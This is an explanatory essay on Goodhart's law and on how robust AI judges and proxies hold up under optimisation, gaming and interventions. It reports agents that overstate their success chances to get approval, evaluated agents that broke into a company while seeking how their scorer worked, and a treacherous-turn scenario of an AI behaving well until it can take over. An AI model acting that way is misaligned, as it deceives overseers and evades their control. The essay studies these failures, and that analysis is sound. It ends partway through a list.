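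The direction of an error also matters. Someone using the faulty instrument to find windy sites for turbines would underrate the windiest ones, which can cause regret but doesn't violate uniform robustness. Using it to find sites safe from storms would violate uniform robustness, because it would overrate the most dangerous ones.

### A good correlation with a bad end point

Suppose that in Garrabrant's example of normal variables cut off by a disc, U and V each have a standard deviation of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the disc has a radius of 5. The cut removes only about 3 points in 10,000, so an ordinary sample would look much the same without it.

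Without the disc, candidates with a score of u would have an average true value of 0.9u, with a standard deviation of σ = √0.19, or about 0.436. The disc removes every candidate with a true value above √(25 − u²). Except at scores very close to 5, the average that remains is

E[V | U = u] ≈ 0.9u − σ · φ(a)/Φ(a), where a = (√(25 − u²) − 0.9u)/σ.

Here φ(a) is the height of the standard normal curve at a, and Φ(a) is the area to its left.

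| Score | Highest possible true value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.58 | 1.80 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 2.70 |
| 3.6 | 3.47 | 3.02 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 2.80 |
| 4.5 | 2.18 | 2.09 |
| 4.9 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

The average peaks at about 3.0 when the score is about 3.6, then falls to zero at the maximum score of 5.

Each candidate is a point in the disc, and its score is one of its coordinates. Moving the point a distance δ changes the score by at most δ, so the judge has small-change robustness. But it overrates the highest-scoring point by 5, so it is not uniformly robust for any tolerance below 5.

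Whether the judge has search-limited robustness depends on how the searcher works. The best of a million random draws typically scores about 4, and candidates with that score are worth 2.8 on average. The chance that any of the million is overrated by more than 3 is only about one in 100,000. But a searcher who can alter a candidate directly could move it towards higher scores until it reaches the edge of the disc, then along the edge to the point where true value is zero.

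### States nobody has observed

Uniform robustness removes both forms of the extremal effect within its domain, because the true value there is at most ε below the score. If the domain contains only states that people have checked, the guarantee doesn't cover the states where extremal effects occur. Extending the guarantee to other states requires some reason to think that the judge won't overrate them.

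Random testing alone cannot give us reason to expect robustness in extreme states. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models the states of the world as points in an n-dimensional cube, with true value varying continuously between 0 and 1. A judge passes the paper's test if the probability that its score for a randomly drawn state is wrong by more than α is below β. The paper proves that, however small α and β are, some judge passes the test but leads a sufficiently powerful optimiser to the worst possible true value.

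The proof starts with a nearly accurate judge and adds a spike that raises the worst state's score to 1. The spike can be thin enough for the judge to pass. In a simpler example from the same paper, an agent controls the switches for two trains. Letting both go straight is worth 0.9, turning one is worth 0.7 or 0.4 depending on which, and turning both causes a crash worth 0. A judge that scores the first three options correctly and gives the crash 1.0 is wrong about only one option in four, but an optimiser will choose the crash.

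These theorems show that such judges exist. Cross and colleagues do not say how often training would produce one, and they describe the judge with the spike as not particularly natural. They expect that if the test is strong, the most natural judges will be well aligned with what people want.

Testing would be more informative if we knew something about how fast the error can change. If the error cannot change by more than 5 per unit of distance and one state is overrated by 1, every state within 0.1 of it must be overrated by at least 0.5. In one dimension, these make up 20% of all states (unless the overrated state is near an end), so random tests would soon find one. But in 20 dimensions they make up less than one part in 10²¹. This argument also needs true value to change slowly, which small-change robustness does not guarantee. For example, a small change to the switches can turn a second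 train and so change the true value by a very large amount.

If true value has a known minimum, a judge can also give that minimum to every unfamiliar state. This requires no knowledge of those states' true values, but a judge of drug designs that worked this way would never favour a new class of drug. The judge must also recognise unfamiliar states, which is impossible if they produce ordinary-looking records.

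The best justification would be an understanding of why the relationship holds. An engineer with a good theory of the atmosphere can predict winds at heights where nobody has taken a measurement. No comparably reliable theory exists for a judge of what people want.

### Leaving something out

A proxy can measure some things perfectly and omit others that matter. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case. In the model, true value depends on several attributes, such as the quality and diversity of the content a website recommends. Raising any attribute increases true value, but the attributes compete for limited resources. The proxy increases with every attribute it includes, but it omits at least one.

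"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

This may do little harm if the minimum is tolerable. Their main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy pushes true value below any given level. The first is that, for any level of true value, the states that are both feasible and at least that good form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that if the world changes far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute omitted from the proxy can fall low enough.

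For example, suppose a technician divides two hours a day between repairs and safety checks, and each activity is worth the natural logarithm of the hours spent on it. The best division is one hour each, which gives a total true value of 0. A supervisor scores only the repairs, and measures their worth exactly. If the technician starts with half an hour of repairs, true value is −0.29. Moving time from checks to repairs first raises true value to 0, then lowers it to −3.9 when checks take 0.01 hours and to −8.5 when they take 0.0001 hours. True value has no lower limit, although the score can never rise above 0.69.

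This result depends on the diminishing returns. If an hour were worth 1 in every activity, moving time between activities would leave true value at 2, and the omission would do no harm. The first condition rules out cases like this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommendation system whose true value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, with the sum of their squares limited to 100. Suppose the first two attributes start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. If the proxy counts only the first two and each pair changes together, optimizing the proxy first raises true value to 20, when all four equal 5, and then lowers it to about 14.1, when the first two are about 7.07 and the others are zero. True value falls no further because negative amounts of diversity, once squared, would also count toward the limit. The example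 therefore shows true value falling below its starting point, but not unlimited harm.

Whether such an omission counts as an exploitable input depends on the definition of robustness:

- Small-change robustness permits it, because the supervisor's score doesn't react at all when the technician skips checks.
- Uniform robustness over states of the world forbids it if the omission matters by more than ε. With ε = 0.1, the supervisor overrates any day with less than about 54 minutes of checks.
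- Uniform robustness over records permits it, as it did with the photographs of the robot hand. A record of repairs can have the right score for an average ordinary day, even if the technician later stops doing checks.
- Search-limited robustness forbids it in practice, because the optimiser barely needs to search. Once repairs take more than an hour, every further increase in the score lowers true value.

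A developer who reports that nobody can fool a judge may mean only that nobody can fool it about the things it measures. Leaving other things unmeasured can still cause harm.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first prevents the optimiser from changing any attribute the proxy omits, so every gain in the score is a real gain. But the technician in the example would then be stuck with half an hour of repairs, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. In the second, a person changes the proxy at regular intervals. Under some further assumptions, combining the two leads to the best possible state. At each step, the proxy includes the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resources, while the rest stay fixed. A person must therefore supply the missing information during optimisation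 by identifying those attributes at every step.

Including every attribute in the proxy does not solve the problem either. Cross and colleagues report an objection by Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, that the model considers only proxies that ignore some attributes. They therefore study proxies that increase with every attribute but weigh them differently from how people do. Optimising such a proxy leads to the frontier, where no attribute can rise unless another falls. They prove that, when the possible states are bounded, some proxy of this kind leads to the worst point on the frontier.

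Suppose two attributes a and b cannot be negative, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 1, and true value is 2a + b. The best state is worth about 2.24. A proxy of a + 2b leads to a state worth 1.79, and one that gives almost all its weight to b leads to a state worth about 1. That is the worst point on this frontier, so the proxy can lose at most about 55% of the available value. The loss would be greater if the frontier contained a terrible state. In an example from the paper, a restaurant's agent pursues both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but could give up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals.

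### How much information a safe proxy needs

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a proxy must reveal about true value to remain safe under full optimisation. They consider proxies that score outcomes, regardless of how the agent brings them about. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold v, which they place between the value of optimising an unrelated objective and the value of acting with no knowledge of the environment or of what people want. To avoid catastrophe on average, the proxy must contain at least

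(1/p) · KL(v ‖ w) bits of information about true value.

Here p is a capable agent's best chance of producing any particular outcome, averaged over the environments it might face. The number w is the average value of optimising the best unrelated objective, plus half the standard deviation of that value. The KL term compares two coins that land heads with probabilities v and w.

If v = 0.5 and w = 0.001, the KL term is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The KL term is multiplied by 1/p because any particular good outcome may be unattainable, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

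Half a gigabyte is not prohibitive, but Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and a proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. With v = 0.5, the KL term reaches one terabyte only if w is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion, and their theorem does not show that real tasks are this extreme.

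The theorem makes several strong assumptions. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns everything about the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected score. True value is unrelated to which outcomes the agent can attain. The values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one blackout is bad doesn't help predict whether another is.

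Marklund and colleagues relax the last assumption by grouping outcomes of equal value into known categories. The bound then depends on the agent's chance of reaching a category. They argue that this chance is about as small as the chance of reaching one particular outcome, but this assumes that all outcomes in a category are equally attainable. A capable agent might easily reach a broad category such as "the power stays on all year", even if most ways of doing so are closed to it. If p is close to 1 for such a category, the requirement in the earlier example falls to about 4 bits.

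The result does not rule out a robust judge, but under its assumptions, making a judge harder to fool helps only if the process adds enough information about true value. Training the judge on newly discovered exploits could add this information if people supply the correct scores. The designer could also keep correcting the proxy while the agent works, an approach that Marklund and colleagues suggest but that their theorem does not cover.

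### Stopping before the maximum

If a developer cannot extend a judge's guarantee to extreme states, they can instead keep the optimiser away from those states. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric account of when to stop optimising. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The points for all possible policies form a shape with flat faces. The average score and the average true value each increase at a constant rate in some fixed direction.

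At first, the optimiser can move through the interior in the direction that raises the score fastest. This also raises true value if that direction is less than 90 degrees from the one that raises true value fastest. When the optimiser reaches a face, it has to turn and move along it, which may lower true value. The same thing happened to the searcher who slid along the edge of the disc.

Suppose a policy is a point (x, y), with x + y ≤ 1 and y ≥ −1. The score is x and the true value is x + 2y, so their directions are about 63 degrees apart. Starting from (0, 0), the optimiser moves to (1, 0), and true value rises from 0 to 1. It then slides along the boundary x + y = 1 to (2, −1). The score rises to 2, but true value falls back to 0.

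Karwowski and colleagues prove that a developer can avoid the fall by stopping the optimiser once the score gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum rate, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the two directions. In the example, the threshold is 0.89. The first stretch gains 1 per unit of distance and the second gains only 0.71, so the optimiser stops at (1, 0), where true value is highest.

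This caution can sacrifice true value, because the angle does not determine which side of the score's direction true value lies on. If true value were x − 2y, the angle would be the same, but continuing to (2, −1) would raise true value from 1 to 4. In experiments on small simulated environments, Karwowski and colleagues found that, without early stopping, true value rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment.

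The method also needs a reliable upper limit on the angle. If the developer's limit is too small, true value may fall as far as it would have without early stopping. The angle depends on rewards in every situation a policy could reach, including rare ones, so a developer who estimates it from ordinary situations may get it wrong.

Marklund and colleagues prove a related result for an optimiser with a KL penalty that keeps it close to uninformed behaviour. However little information a proxy may contain, some proxy and some strength of penalty together do better on average than uninformed behaviour, provided some of the best uninformed policies can turn out better than others. This result, which they call Goldilocks' law, shows that a suitable amount of optimisation exists but not how to find it. They also acknowledge that limiting an AI system's capabilities limits the value it can produce.

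A quantilizer limits optimisation by picking at random from the top fraction q of ordinary options instead of taking the highest-scoring one. It does this without needing an estimate of the angle. *Goodhart Taxonomy* recommends quantilization for extremal effects, and Cross and colleagues suggest it as an alternative to maximising. In the disc example, picking from the top one in a thousand gives an average true value of about 2.9, whereas the point with the highest possible score has a true value of zero.

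A quantilizer picks at random from the top fraction q of options, so it makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as it would be under ordinary sampling. If a fraction β of ordinary options is badly overrated, the chance of choosing one is at most β/q. With β at one in a million and q at one in a thousand, that chance is at most 0.1%. Random testing can show that badly overrated options are rare, but it can't rule them out. It is therefore more useful for a quantilizer, which limits how often such options are chosen, than for a maximiser.

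But the quantilizer gives up some of the benefit of an accurate judge. If scores were exactly right and normally distributed, the top one in a thousand would average 3.37 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of a million would average 4.86.

The protection also depends on the ordinary options being safe enough. If one in a thousand is disastrous and q is one in a thousand, the upper limit on the chance of disaster is 100%. A 0.1% chance of disaster per decision becomes about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 1,000 independent decisions. To show with 95% confidence that no more than one option in a million is badly overrated, a developer needs about three million random checks without a failure. If the developer then halves q to get better options, they need twice as many checks to keep the same limit on the risk.

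## Does robustness help against interventions and agents with other goals?

Best-of-n and quantilizers choose among options that already exist. An optimiser that can act on the world can also get a high score by changing whatever produces the score. Other people or AI systems that know how the score works can do the same for their own ends.

### Three kinds of intervention

Manheim and Garrabrant describe three places where an intervention can break the link between proxy and goal.

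A shared-cause intervention changes something that affects both the proxy and the goal. In their example, students take two tests, and their teacher trains them in general test-taking skills. Suppose a student's result on each test is the sum of a general skill, with a standard deviation of 1, and an unrelated part, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that both average 0. The two results then have a correlation of 0.8, so a school can use the first test to predict the second. Among 1,000 students, the top scorer on the first test averages 3.62 on it and 2.90 on the second. Now suppose the teacher raises everyone's general skill to the same level, 2. The top scorer still averages 3.62 on the first test, but only 2 on the second, like everyone else. The training helped the students by raising their average on the second test from 0 to 2, but it made the first test useless for choosing among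 them.

An intermediary intervention changes a step between the goal and the proxy. For instance, a student's knowledge determines the answers she writes, and her answers determine her mark. If someone gives her the answers beforehand, her mark goes up but her knowledge stays the same.

Metric manipulation changes the proxy itself, as when a teacher alters the grades. If the teacher alters only some of them, the grades still give some information about learning, but less than before.

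None of this requires a mistake about how the proxy and the goal are related. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses wind speeds to decide where to build windmills, which themselves slow the wind. Suppose the planner's wind map is accurate before construction, and each windmill on a site lowers the wind speed there by 2% of its original value. A windmill's power is proportional to the cube of the wind speed, so 13 windmills produce about 5.3 times as much power as one windmill in undisturbed wind. With 25 windmills, the wind speed halves, each windmill produces an eighth of its original power, and the total falls to about 3.1 times that of one windmill in undisturbed wind.

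### Altered records

Suppose a student knows 40% of the material, so V = 0.4, and somebody gives her the answers. She hands in a perfect paper, and a careful marker gives it 1.0. That score is right for the paper but overrates the student by 0.6. Better marking would not help, because the paper has no errors to find. Suppose instead that she takes the test without the answers and gets 0.4, and a teacher changes the score to 1.0 in the school's files. The marker's score was right about both the paper and the student, but nobody uses it any more.

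A judge can therefore be perfectly robust over records without preventing either effect. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a similar example, in which a person avoids doctors because people who hear nothing bad about their health are usually healthy. A judge could read this person's medical file without error, but avoiding doctors still wouldn't make the person healthier.

Uniform robustness over states of the world removes the harm, provided that U means the number the optimiser finally uses and the states include those in which someone has leaked the answers or changed the files. With ε = 0.1, any intervention that brings the score to 1.0 must then leave true value at 0.9 or higher. In the windmill example, the planner would have to score the site as it will be with the windmills on it.

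This guarantee limits overrating, but it does not preserve the correlation. If the teacher's training made all students equally good, even a judge with errors below 0.1 would rank them by its errors alone. That would do little harm, because the students would barely differ in true value.

A school can get closer to this kind of robustness by supervising the exam, writing new questions and locking up the files. None of these measures changes how the marker reads a paper. If the school can't rule out a leak, it has the same problem as in the example of the photographed robot hand, and the marker has to treat every good paper as if the student had seen the answers.

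Garrabrant's remedy is to check that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on the proxy. This would stop an optimiser that is pursuing the goal from intervening on a proxy that doesn't cause it, but it wouldn't stop one that is pursuing a high proxy score.

### Two senses of "adversarial"

In machine learning, an adversarial input is one built to make a model err. In Garrabrant's taxonomy, an adversarial effect requires an agent with some other goal W, who arranges for high scores to coincide with high W. One way to do this is to build an input that the judge overrates. A uniformly robust judge rules out that method, but the agent may have others that involve no error by the judge.

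One of these is to influence which candidates exist. Suppose a town asks a contractor for bridge designs and has a judge that scores every design exactly. The best possible design is worth 0.9 to the town, but the contractor submits only designs that use its own steel, because it makes more money on them. The best of these is worth 0.6, and the judge picks it. The guarantee that the chosen candidate is within 2ε of the best holds with ε = 0, but it covers only the designs submitted. The town loses 0.3 even though the contractor never deceived the judge about any design it submitted. Inviting other contractors to compete would help the town more than improving the judge.

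Manheim and Garrabrant have a statistical model of such influence, which they relate to Campbell's law, the social scientist Donald Campbell's version of Goodhart's idea. The agent sees how the optimiser's score works and filters the possible states by its own measure, W·X, where W is the agent's goal and X is the error. This product is high when both are large and have the same sign. Suppose W, X and the true value V are independent and standard normal, and the agent removes every state in which W and X have opposite signs. If the optimiser then takes the best-scoring of 1,000 states, W averages about 0.80 in the chosen state, instead of the zero it would average without the agent. The optimiser would not detect the change, because the scores have the same distribution as before and the chosen state's true value still averages 2.29.

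(Manheim and Garrabrant say that the agent's measure has no correlation with its goal across all states if X is normal. That is true only if X also has a mean of zero.)

The agent's gain doesn't make the optimiser worse off in this example, because V and W are independent. It would if they competed for the same resources, as Garrabrant assumes. A stricter filter would also do harm, even without competition, because it would keep mostly states with large errors, and a high score would then be weaker evidence of true value.

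Uniform robustness weakens this model by limiting X to at most ε. Errors within this tolerance may be harmless if they are random, but an agent who knows them can push them all in one direction. Suppose a company's auditors overlook any invoice that is wrong by $100 or less. If honest errors are equally likely to be anywhere between −$100 and $100, the total error over 1,000 invoices will typically be below $2,000. A supplier that overcharges by $100 each time takes $100,000. So ε should depend on how many decisions the judge will make and whether anyone has a reason to exploit the tolerance.

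### Rewards that change behaviour

In the bridge example, the contractor had its own goals from the start. Optimisers also create such goals when they reward people for high scores. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so counts questions toward the grade. Students will then ask questions that get in the way of learning. Similarly, rewarding attendance may fill the classroom with students who sleep or disrupt the lesson.

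Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases cobra effects, after a story about colonial India that may not be true. The authorities offered a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to kill them, which left more cobras than before. The breeders turned in real cobras, so even an inspector who could identify every snake correctly would have paid them. A judge that scored the number of cobras at large would not have rewarded them.

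They distinguish this from a non-causal cobra effect, in which the person receiving the reward only selects. Suppose an employer pays a recruiter for sending applicants with high test scores, and the recruiter tests 1,000 people and sends the one who scores highest. Nobody has cheated or even practised, but if the test is like the noisy judge in the earlier best-of-1,000 example, the applicant's score is 0.72 too high on average. An employer who thinks the recruiter tested only one person will find that such applicants disappoint more often than expected. A correction for noise works as well here as it did when the employer selected, because it depends only on the score.

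### Keeping the score secret

If agents cause trouble because they know the proxy, the optimiser could keep the proxy secret. *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests this for adversaries that are not superintelligent. Manheim also suggests choosing the measure at random or only after people have acted, but he warns that secrecy makes a system look unfair and reduces people's trust in it.

According to *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015), keeping a decision rule secret isn't a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions. AI agents may also try to discover the rule. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer in their evaluation worked.

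### Gaming a published rule

Hardt and colleagues instead ask how well a judge can do when everyone knows its rule. They model this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant can then change his features, at a cost, before Jury applies the rule. Jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they changed anything.

In their example, a school has learned that children from homes with many books do well, and parents who hear of this can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose a book costs $10 and a place at the school is worth slightly more than $1,000 to every family, so each will buy up to 100 books to get in. If the school wants the families who already had at least 100 books, it should require 200. Exactly those families will then qualify, so the school makes no mistakes, even though those who had fewer than 200 books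 game the rule by buying the rest.

Jury can do this whenever costs are separable, meaning roughly that each state has a number and the cost of moving between two states is the difference between their numbers. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for this case that learns a nearly optimal rule from examples. They also prove that for general costs, even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists if P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. In tests on spam from a Brazilian social network, their algorithm did better than a standard classifier even when there was only a little gaming and their cost estimates were quite inaccurate.

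The higher bar forces a family that already owned 100 books to spend $1,000 on books it doesn't want, to prove something that was already true. Its robustness is also search-limited, with the budget measured in dollars, so it works only if families spend no more than the school expected. If a place becomes valuable enough that families will buy 150 books, those who started with 50 will get in.

### Gaming and improvement

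*Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) points out that the original model assumes that what people deserve stays the same when their features change. This is true of someone who buys books and never reads them. But some people respond to a rule by getting better at what it is meant to measure, and a judge that blocks every response will also block this improvement.

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines a rule as encouraging improvement if people's responses to it raise the average true value, and gaming otherwise. In its example, a software company favours applicants who have contributed to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. This is improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, and gaming if good engineers merely happen to contribute more. The company's data could look the same in both cases.

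Miller and colleagues show that a rule can rely on a feature that doesn't cause the goal without encouraging gaming, because people's responses also depend on costs. Suppose practice improves skill one for one, skill improves a portfolio one for one, and the employer scores only the portfolio. An applicant can practise more, by an amount a, and can also raise the portfolio's score directly, for a total rise of b. If this costs a² + ½b², the applicant's best choice is a = 0 and b = 1, which is pure gaming. If practice also makes a portfolio easier to polish, the cost might instead be a² − ab + ½b². The best choice is then a = 1 and b = 2, and skill rises by 1.

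The second case counts as improvement by their definition, even though the score rose by 2 and skill by only 1. A rule can improve people's skill and still overrate them more than before, so good incentives do not guarantee uniform robustness.

The paper's main theorem is that designing good incentives requires causal knowledge. Suppose we know which pairs of variables have a direct causal link, but not which variable in each pair is the cause. Suppose also that a procedure can take data and how hard each variable is to change, then either find a rule that encourages improvement or report that none exists. For each pair, we set one variable as the goal and let people change only the other. If the procedure finds a rule, the variable people can change is the cause; otherwise, the goal is the cause. Running the procedure once per pair therefore reveals the direction of every link, which generally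 can't be determined from observational data alone.

The proof assumes that changing a cause in the right way always raises its effect on average. Miller and colleagues stress that they have not shown the task to be impossible, since experiments can supply causal knowledge. Collecting more examples of ordinary records, however accurately labelled, may not tell someone building a judge how people will respond to the score or whether their response will do any good.

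Causal knowledge can give a stronger guarantee than the school's higher bar. In *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026) consider a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income affects repayment, while education may be correlated with repayment only because both depend on social background. Suppose people repay if their income, in thousands of dollars, plus a hidden factor between −10 and 10 is at least 40. Everyone with an income of 50 or more will repay, nobody below 30 will, and those in between may or may not. The bank ignores education and requires an income of 50. If everyone is willing to raise their income by at least 20 to get a loan, everyone in between will reach 50 and repay, and anyone still below 50 would have defaulted.

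Góis and colleagues prove that such a rule makes no errors once people are willing to adapt enough, and still makes none if they become willing to adapt more. In the example, people who start below 30 might then also reach 50, and they would repay too. The 200-book bar fails as soon as families' budgets grow, because owning more books doesn't make someone a better student.

The theorem assumes that the hidden factor matters only within a limited range and that everyone in that range can move out of it. When these conditions fail, a causal rule may lose accuracy by ignoring informative features. The theorem also assumes that the income reported on the form is real, so a forged payslip defeats the bank just as the leaked answers defeated the marker.

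*Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (2026) cites an earlier finding that a rule can encourage improvement only when some way of improving is more cost-efficient than every way of gaming. It argues that the design of the classifier can still encourage improvement in the long run even when that condition isn't met.

### When a report also decides

Sometimes the judge has to rely on what the agent says about itself. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an AI agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy. The rule is strictly proper, which means that an agent that cared only about this reward would do best only by reporting its real belief. But the report also determines whether the agent is allowed to act, and the agent values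 that permission.

They show that, as long as the agent doesn't value permission too much, the approval rule that is best for the overseer always gives some agents a reason to exaggerate. In their running example, the overseer wants to approve actions with at least a 0.4 chance of success. An agent that believes the chance is p but reports r loses (r − p)², and it gains 0.09 if it gets permission. If the overseer approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent that believes the chance is 0.15 will report 0.4, since it loses only 0.0625 by lying. All agents with beliefs between 0.1 and 0.4 will get permission they shouldn't have.

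The overseer should set the approval threshold at 0.7. An agent whose belief is 0.5 will then report 0.7, losing 0.04 to get permission, while one whose belief is 0.3 would lose 0.16 by doing the same and so will report honestly. The cutoff for overstating is exactly 0.4, so the overseer approves the right actions, even though every agent with a belief between 0.4 and 0.7 overstates it. Anyone who treats those reports as the agents' actual beliefs, for instance to estimate how many projects will succeed, will be misled.

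The bar depends on how much the agent wants permission, but not on how common good and bad proposals are. If permission is really worth 0.16, agents whose belief is above 0.3 will claim 0.7. If it is worth more than 0.36, an agent whose belief is just below 0.4 will claim certainty, and no fixed bar can separate the good proposals from the bad.

### Good behaviour while the judge is watching

An agent might value permission far more than accuracy. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of a treacherous turn, in which an AI system behaves well until it is powerful enough to take over. Here V is doing what people want forever. U is doing what people want in training, when the system can't yet take over. W is whatever the system wants to do with the universe. A system that understands its situation can get a perfect score on U by behaving well in training while it waits for the chance to take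 over.

A judge that scores every training episode correctly can still fail to distinguish a system that will go on behaving well from one that will not. If the two systems behave identically in every training episode, they have the same record, so the judge has to give them the same score. To be uniformly robust over whole systems, including what they do later, it would have to score both according to the worse one. Nearly every well-behaved system shares its record with some possible treacherous one, so such a judge would approve almost no systems.

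Making the judge harder to fool does not help, because the second system never tries to fool it with a bad answer. Other kinds of evidence might help, such as tests that let the system believe it could take over, or an understanding of its internal workings. The judge could also keep scoring each action before it takes effect, and give the first harmful one a low score. But this protects people only until the system can act without the judge's approval, which is the case of concern.

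Garrabrant writes that we understand very little about how to avoid adversarial effects. Besides secrecy, his only suggestion, which he stresses is not a good plan, is to choose a very simple proxy and optimise it so hard that adversaries cannot influence the result. For example, someone who asks a powerful search process for a good plan to reach Mars may get one that builds a superintelligence, which reaches Mars but also kills everyone. If the proxy is reaching Mars as fast as possible, the search may reject that plan for a quicker one that just describes a rocket. But the fastest rocket may accelerate too hard for its passengers to survive, which is an extremal effect instead of an adversarial one.

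### Is "adversarial" one category?

These cases have little in common except an agent with another goal, which supports the complaint in *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* that the category is too broad. The critic later accepted it as a good category but still wanted to divide it up. One proposed subcategory is corrupted information, where an agent finds it easier to deceive the principal than to achieve the goal. For example, executives with bonuses for high reported earnings inflated their companies' accounts. Another is an incentive that points the wrong way locally, even if the best possible outcome gets the highest score. In a story the critic quotes, an agent being trained to cross a room lost points for mistakes and rarely succeeded. Walking out of bounds ended the attempt with a score of zero, so the agent learned to leave at once.

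Uniform robustness over states of the world rules out inflated accounts, but it may not stop the agent from leaving the room, because zero could be the right score for leaving. The fault may instead be that the judge underrates failed attempts from which the agent could learn, and uniform robustness allows any amount of underrating.

In reply to the critic, Manheim argued that a single agent could also produce every failure that involves several agents, and that the cause is misaligned goals or poor coordination. This fits the altered grades and the recruiter's lucky applicant, so it is probably more useful to ask what the agent does to the score, the record or the set of candidates than to ask whether robustness removes "the adversarial effect".

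### Does a safe system need a robust judge?

A more basic objection is that safety should not depend on robustness to adversaries. If a system is looking for ways around its safety measures, its designers have already made a serious mistake, and they should build one that doesn't.

The usual reply is that a search for high scores finds the judge's errors even if nothing in the system wants to find them. Defenders of the objection answer that a sensible agent doesn't search that way. For example, a prospector who wants gold could mistake some unusual kinds of pyrite for it, but she has no reason to look for convincing pyrite or make it. She looks where gold has been found before, using methods that have worked. Her judgement only has to be good enough for the rocks she will meet, which is a much lower standard than being right about every rock a forger could make.

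This is a reasonable point about an agent that already wants the right thing, although its judgement must still be sound in new conditions. If the prospector moves to a region full of unfamiliar pyrite, she may collect it in good faith. The point does not apply to best-of-n, which picks the highest score however it was produced, or to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever scored well. If either method used an assayer's verdicts as the score, it would favour any prospecting habit that brought in rocks the assayer overrates. So a judge used in training needs to be robust, even if the finished system would never look for the judge's mistakes.

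The objection is also right that robustness cannot make up for an agent's wrong goals. A judge that nobody can fool accurately scores both the contractor with its own steel and the system that waits for its chance.

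## What happens when real proxies are made more robust?

No known proxy for a complicated task is uniformly robust, so researchers can only compare more robust proxies with less robust ones. Early comparisons used pictures, where anyone can look at the highest-scoring result and see whether it is good.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) searched for pictures that image classifiers would label with high confidence. They easily produced pictures that no person could recognise but the classifiers labelled with 99.99% confidence. One example was white-noise static labelled as a lion.

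Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran a similar search on classifiers that were robust to small changes. They trained each classifier on pictures slightly altered in whatever way most increased its error. They then took a random image with roughly the colouring of some class of objects and altered it step by step to raise the classifier's score for that class, which produced recognisable pictures.

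An ordinary classifier responds to patterns too faint for people to notice, and an optimiser can raise the score by adding many of them. A classifier with small-change robustness hardly responds to faint patterns, so the optimiser has to make visible changes, such as adding stripes to turn a horse into a zebra. The classifier did not need to be very accurate for this to work, since the one that Santurkar and colleagues used for 1,000 kinds of object was right only 45% of the time.

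These results fall well short of uniform robustness. Santurkar and colleagues kept each picture within a fixed distance of its starting point, so they did not search all possible images for the highest score. One of their robust classifiers also told horses from zebras partly by the background, so raising its zebra score could change the background instead of the animal. This is a causal Goodhart effect, because the optimiser changes something that merely tends to accompany zebras. Robustness to small changes doesn't prevent it, because a change of background is large and easy to see.

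Checking the pictures with another model caused a further problem. The Inception Score is higher when a separate classifier labels generated pictures confidently. The pictures scored 259, while BigGAN, then a leading image generator, scored 233. But on a measure of how far generated pictures differ statistically from real ones, where lower is better, they scored 36.0 and BigGAN scored 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues explain that pictures optimised against one classifier tend to make other classifiers confident too. The Inception Score therefore probably overstated how well their method performed.

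Robust classifiers also help when a separate model keeps the pictures realistic. A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture in small steps, and a classifier can steer it towards a desired class. In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), steering with a robust classifier gave better pictures than steering with an ordinary one.

### How true value rises and falls

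Judges of text are harder to test, because people would have to rate a great many answers. Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, which they call the gold model, in place of people. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on most of these labels, and then optimised language models against the smaller reward models. The smaller model's score is U and the gold model's score is V.

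As optimisation continued, V first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in V was close to

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

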